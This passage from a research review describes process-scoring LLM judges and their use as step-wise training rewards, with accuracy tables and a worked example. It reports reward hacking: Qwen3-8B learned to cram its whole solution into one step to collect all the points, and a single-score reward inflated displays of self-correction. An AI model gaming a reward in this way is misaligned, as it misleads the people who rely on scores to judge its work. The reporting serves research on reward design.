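Kwok and colleagues also scored unfinished runs to see whether the score tracks an agent's progress. The rank correlation between step number and score was 0.848 in successful runs, where the score rose fairly steadily, and 0.769 in failed runs. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that a run will succeed. Rank correlation considers only the order of the scores, so a run whose score rises from 0.10 to 0.13 can get the same value as one whose score rises from 0.20 to 0.95. How high the score is may separate good runs from bad ones better than whether it is rising.

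### Training on the verdicts

Kwok and colleagues also used their scores to train Qwen3-8B on MATH. Training on final answers gives no signal when every attempt at a problem is wrong, but a judge can still give higher scores to attempts with better reasoning. The benefit was small. The model reached the same accuracy in about 10% fewer training steps.

Xie and colleagues train on the problem-specific checklists described earlier, and add up the points that each step earns. They then compare steps with the same number across several attempts at the same problem. If step k of attempt i earns d points, its training signal is

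(d − mean for step k) / (standard deviation for step k).

Suppose four attempts at the custodian problem all earn 0.2 points for step 1. Each gets a signal of zero for that step because the scores are identical. In step 4, three attempts earn 0.2 and the fourth falls into the trap and gets −1. The mean is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.52. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the three good steps a signal of +0.58 and the faulty one −1.73. The program adds this to a separate signal for the final answer. The comparison is less meaningful if the attempts divide the work differently, because step 2 in one may correspond to step 3 in another.

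The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems after each kind of training.

| Training signal | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| Final answers only | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| Checklist, one score per solution | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Checklist, points for each step | 72.5% | 75.8% |

The last two rows use the same checklists and the same judge, so the difference of about 3 points comes from tying the checklist points to steps. In code, the step-wise method also beat the single score on all four test sets, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Compared with training on test results alone, it scored 1.9 points higher on one set, within 0.2 on two, and 0.7 lower on the fourth.

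The judge's verdicts matched those of two of the researchers on 89.3% of 664 checklist items, and it linked items to the same step as they did 80.7% of the time. Training seems to work despite such mistakes. When Xie and colleagues replaced the judge with the much smaller Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B still reached 71.0%, keeping more than half of the gain over using a single score. An improvement after training is therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts were right.

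They also report that step-wise training made the reasoning sounder. The share of solutions with a right answer and no faulty step rose from 10 of 29 (34.5%) with a single score to 14 of 30 (46.7%). Another LLM judge decided which steps were faulty.

A model can also learn to exploit how a program counts the verdicts. When Xie and colleagues used the raw points without comparing attempts, Qwen3-8B learned to put its whole solution into a single step, which received all the points. Its average accuracy fell to 56.8%, not far above where it started.

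Giving the whole solution one score had a different side effect. On the 2025 AIME problems, the model's self-correcting phrases rose from 0.9 per solution before training to 25.4, compared with 14.8 after step-wise training. Xie and colleagues think the single score rewarded visible effort. But the share of solutions that went round in circles fell from 56.8% before training to 48.1% with the single score and 26.5% with step-wise points. The paper gives no figures for training on final answers alone, so it isn't clear how much of the extra self-correction comes from the checklist.

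Rewarding steps without checking the final answer can also lead to solutions that contradict themselves. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared several rewards for training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. When trained on step rewards alone, the model often wrote reasoning that looked plausible line by line but was inconsistent over the whole solution. A reward that gave 10% of the weight to the final answer led to fewer catastrophic errors.
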